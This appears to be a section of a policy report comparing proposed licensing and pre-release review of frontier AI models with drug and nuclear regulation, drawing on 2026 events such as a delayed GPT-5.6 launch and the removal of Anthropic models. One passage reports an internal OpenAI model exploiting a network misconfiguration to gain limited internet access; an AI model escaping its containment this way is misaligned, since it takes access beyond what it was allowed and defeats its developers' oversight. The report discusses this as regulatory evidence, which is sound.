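Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that, under the order, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the order was a weaker version of a draft that the president had withdrawn because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

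When the president signed the order, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argued that it would in effect create involuntary licensing. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he says events proved him right. His main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches a similar conclusion from the political left. It describes the program as "voluntary" in name only, because developers saw what happened to Anthropic. *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, identifies two other pressures to take part. The benchmark that determines which models the framework covers is classified, so developers have to approach the government to find out whether theirs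 are covered. The government also helps choose which partners get early access, which gives developers a commercial reason to participate.

By this standard, the 1962 drug law was very clear. It described the evidence a company needed and gave the FDA a deadline, though the agency often missed it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the AI framework was still unpublished in October 2026 and its coverage was unclear. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the shifting policy left some in the industry wanting a return to Biden-era regulation. Their reaction fits the experience of utilities in the 1970s, which could plan for a long review more easily than for changing rules.

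Unwritten standards also make favoritism easier. The R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer, who thought the administration's priority had become taking down Anthropic. In the institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026), he and Neil Chilson criticize the takedown as an escalation of government intervention, whatever one thinks of Anthropic's views on regulation. The estimates for drugs and reactors include little of this kind of harm, so they are a poor guide to what improvised licensing might do.

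But the events of 2026 are weaker evidence against a licensing law. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. A government that fears a model is dangerous will probably act whether or not a law sets out how, so the realistic alternative to a licensing law may be more improvised action.

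Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should regulate large AI developers as organizations, rather than particular models or uses. Ball also expects disputes over model releases to end up in court, where developers can argue that restricting a language model restricts speech. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Ball gives this legal problem as one reason he prefers to regulate companies.

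### A delay of 12 days

GPT-5.6 provides the most direct evidence of how long an official review has delayed an AI model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch on June 26 but was holding back at the government's request. The model received clearance on July 8, a delay of 12 days.

The counterfactual is unusually clear because OpenAI said what it would have done on that date. For drugs, economists had to infer the counterfactual from another country or from earlier years. But 12 days may be too low, since OpenAI had already shown the government its plans and might have launched earlier without those talks, and the broad launch may have come some days after the clearance. This is also only one model from one company, under a process that officials were still inventing.

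When the government removed Fable and Mythos, Anthropic had already released Fable and customers were using it. The removal was more like an order to shut down a licensed reactor than a slow review, and it suggests that companies risk losing a product even after launch.

Developers also delay models voluntarily. Around the start of October, OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Estimates of what an AI law costs will have to leave out delays like this one. The same problem arose with drugs, where companies would have adopted some of the new safety tests even without the 1962 amendments.

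The GPT-5.6 case also suggests that AI regulators would face more pressure to approve than the FDA did. Patients rarely knew they were waiting for a drug, so FDA officials had more to fear from approving a harmful one than from being slow. By contrast, Altman publicly announced the GPT-5.6 delay as "bad news", and the government worries about losing its lead in AI. That pressure could reverse quickly after a serious accident, as it did for drugs after thalidomide.

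### Review times and the life of a model

A month's delay matters more for an AI model than for a drug or a reactor, because developers replace their models quickly. OpenAI was preparing to launch the Astra model about three months after it previewed GPT-5.6.

Suppose a developer replaces its best model every six months. A 30-day review would take about a sixth of that time. In the late 1960s, the FDA's average review took 27 months, or about 13 percent of a 17-year patent. By this measure, the 30-day review would be slightly longer than the reviews that led to complaints about the drug lag. A review of 10 to 12 months, as is usual for drugs today, would leave the model out of date before its release.

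The comparison with drugs overstates what an AI developer would lose if every developer faces the same review. A drug's patent keeps running while the FDA decides, but a model loses its value only when a better one comes out, and the review would delay the better model too. Each model would still be the developer's best product for about six months, but that period would start a month later. The developer would lose more if a competitor could skip the review.

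In July 2026, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis proposed a review of AI models lasting up to 30 days, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. It would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of release in the United States. The 30-day limit might not hold, since drug reviews soon took several times as long as the 1962 law allowed. The best counterargument is that after 1992, user fees made the FDA much faster without weakening its standard of evidence. But an AI regulator would have to hire from the same small group of experts as the developers, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects talent to be the regulator's scarcest resource.

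### Models that companies use before release

A drug earns nothing until the FDA approves it, and a reactor produces no electricity until it is licensed. An AI model, however, can be useful to its developer as soon as training ends. It can write code, run experiments and help build its successor while a regulator is still deciding whether the public may use it.

A gate on release therefore may not slow AI research much. It would affect research mainly by delaying revenue. If a developer's revenue triples every year and the review delays all of it by a month, revenue on any given date would be about 9 percent lower. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because customers would keep paying for older models during the review. Even if research spending fell by the full 9 percent, the cut would be much smaller than the 30 percent reduction in capability research under the one-third safety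 share.

Requiring a review before training would delay AI development more than requiring one before release, because the delays would add up. If developers need six months per generation and must then wait 30 days before each new training run, a generation takes seven months, and after six generations they are six months behind. With a review before release, the public would always be one month behind. The wait before training would matter less if developers could prepare data and plan experiments during the review.

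| Where the 30-day review comes | Effect on the public | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Each model arrives a month later | Small, mostly through lost revenue |
| Before each training run, with no useful work during the wait | Delay grows by a month with every generation | Developers train about 14 percent fewer generations a year |

Opponents can reply that requiring approval before release burdens developers little only because it misses much of the danger. In September 2026, according to Lorica, one of OpenAI's internal models exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access, and the company paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. Requiring approval before release would not have prevented this incident. Supporters would then want to require approval for internal use and training as well, where it is more burdensome. *Certified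 Safe* itself suggests that a regulator might begin with approval before release and add approval before training later. It also lists secret use inside companies among the hardest violations to detect.

Some proposals already address internal use. One would make developers evaluate a model before using it to develop the next one. Lorica considers this practical in principle but asks who would set the criteria. Another would require three to nine months of public use before developers could use a model this way. With a new model every six months, researchers would be working with models up to one and a half generations old. Lorica doubts the waiting period would help, because public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a company's research tools.

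The ban on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute has called for would go further. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, it would cover AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that such AI could be developed safely. The ban would work like a requirement for approval before development, but with no deadline and no fixed list of required evidence. The drug and reactor estimates are no guide to how much innovation such a ban would prevent, because neither law stopped an entire line of research.

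### Borrowing from nuclear power

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and urged AI companies to learn from nuclear plants. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's method of releasing products and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as systems become more capable. *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that he wanted "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". According to Constantin, OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

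Careful planning and backup systems are different from the licensing system that American utilities faced in the 1970s, and they need not cost as much. In the 1980s, the best-run nuclear plants met the same strict safety rules as typical plants at less than half the labor cost.

Reactors are a worse guide to what happens after release. A faulty reactor stays in one place, and its operator can shut it down. Gibbons (2026) makes a related point about nuclear weapons in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quoting two experts who see nothing in that field comparable to the public release of a powerful, general-purpose capability. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have already downloaded. This strengthens the case for checking downloadable models before release.

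In November 2026 a Senate proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, borrowed more directly from nuclear regulation. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. The framework would have federal agencies create similar levels for AI within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and review safeguards while they build their models.

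Published levels would answer Ball's complaint that nobody knows the requirements. Examiners inside the companies could also see models before release, which requiring approval before sale cannot guarantee, and they could do much of their work during training rather than delaying release. But on-site inspectors added to costs in the nuclear industry, where Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed about 30 percent of the rise in the containment building's cost to interference by safety staff. A lot would depend on whether examiners could stop work, and on whether a developer had to meet new requirements when the government revised the levels during a training run. The framework does not settle either question.

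The rules companies have accepted so far are lighter. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with AI companies on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Such commitments give the government no veto, so they should add little delay by themselves, though the framework in the June order was also voluntary on paper.
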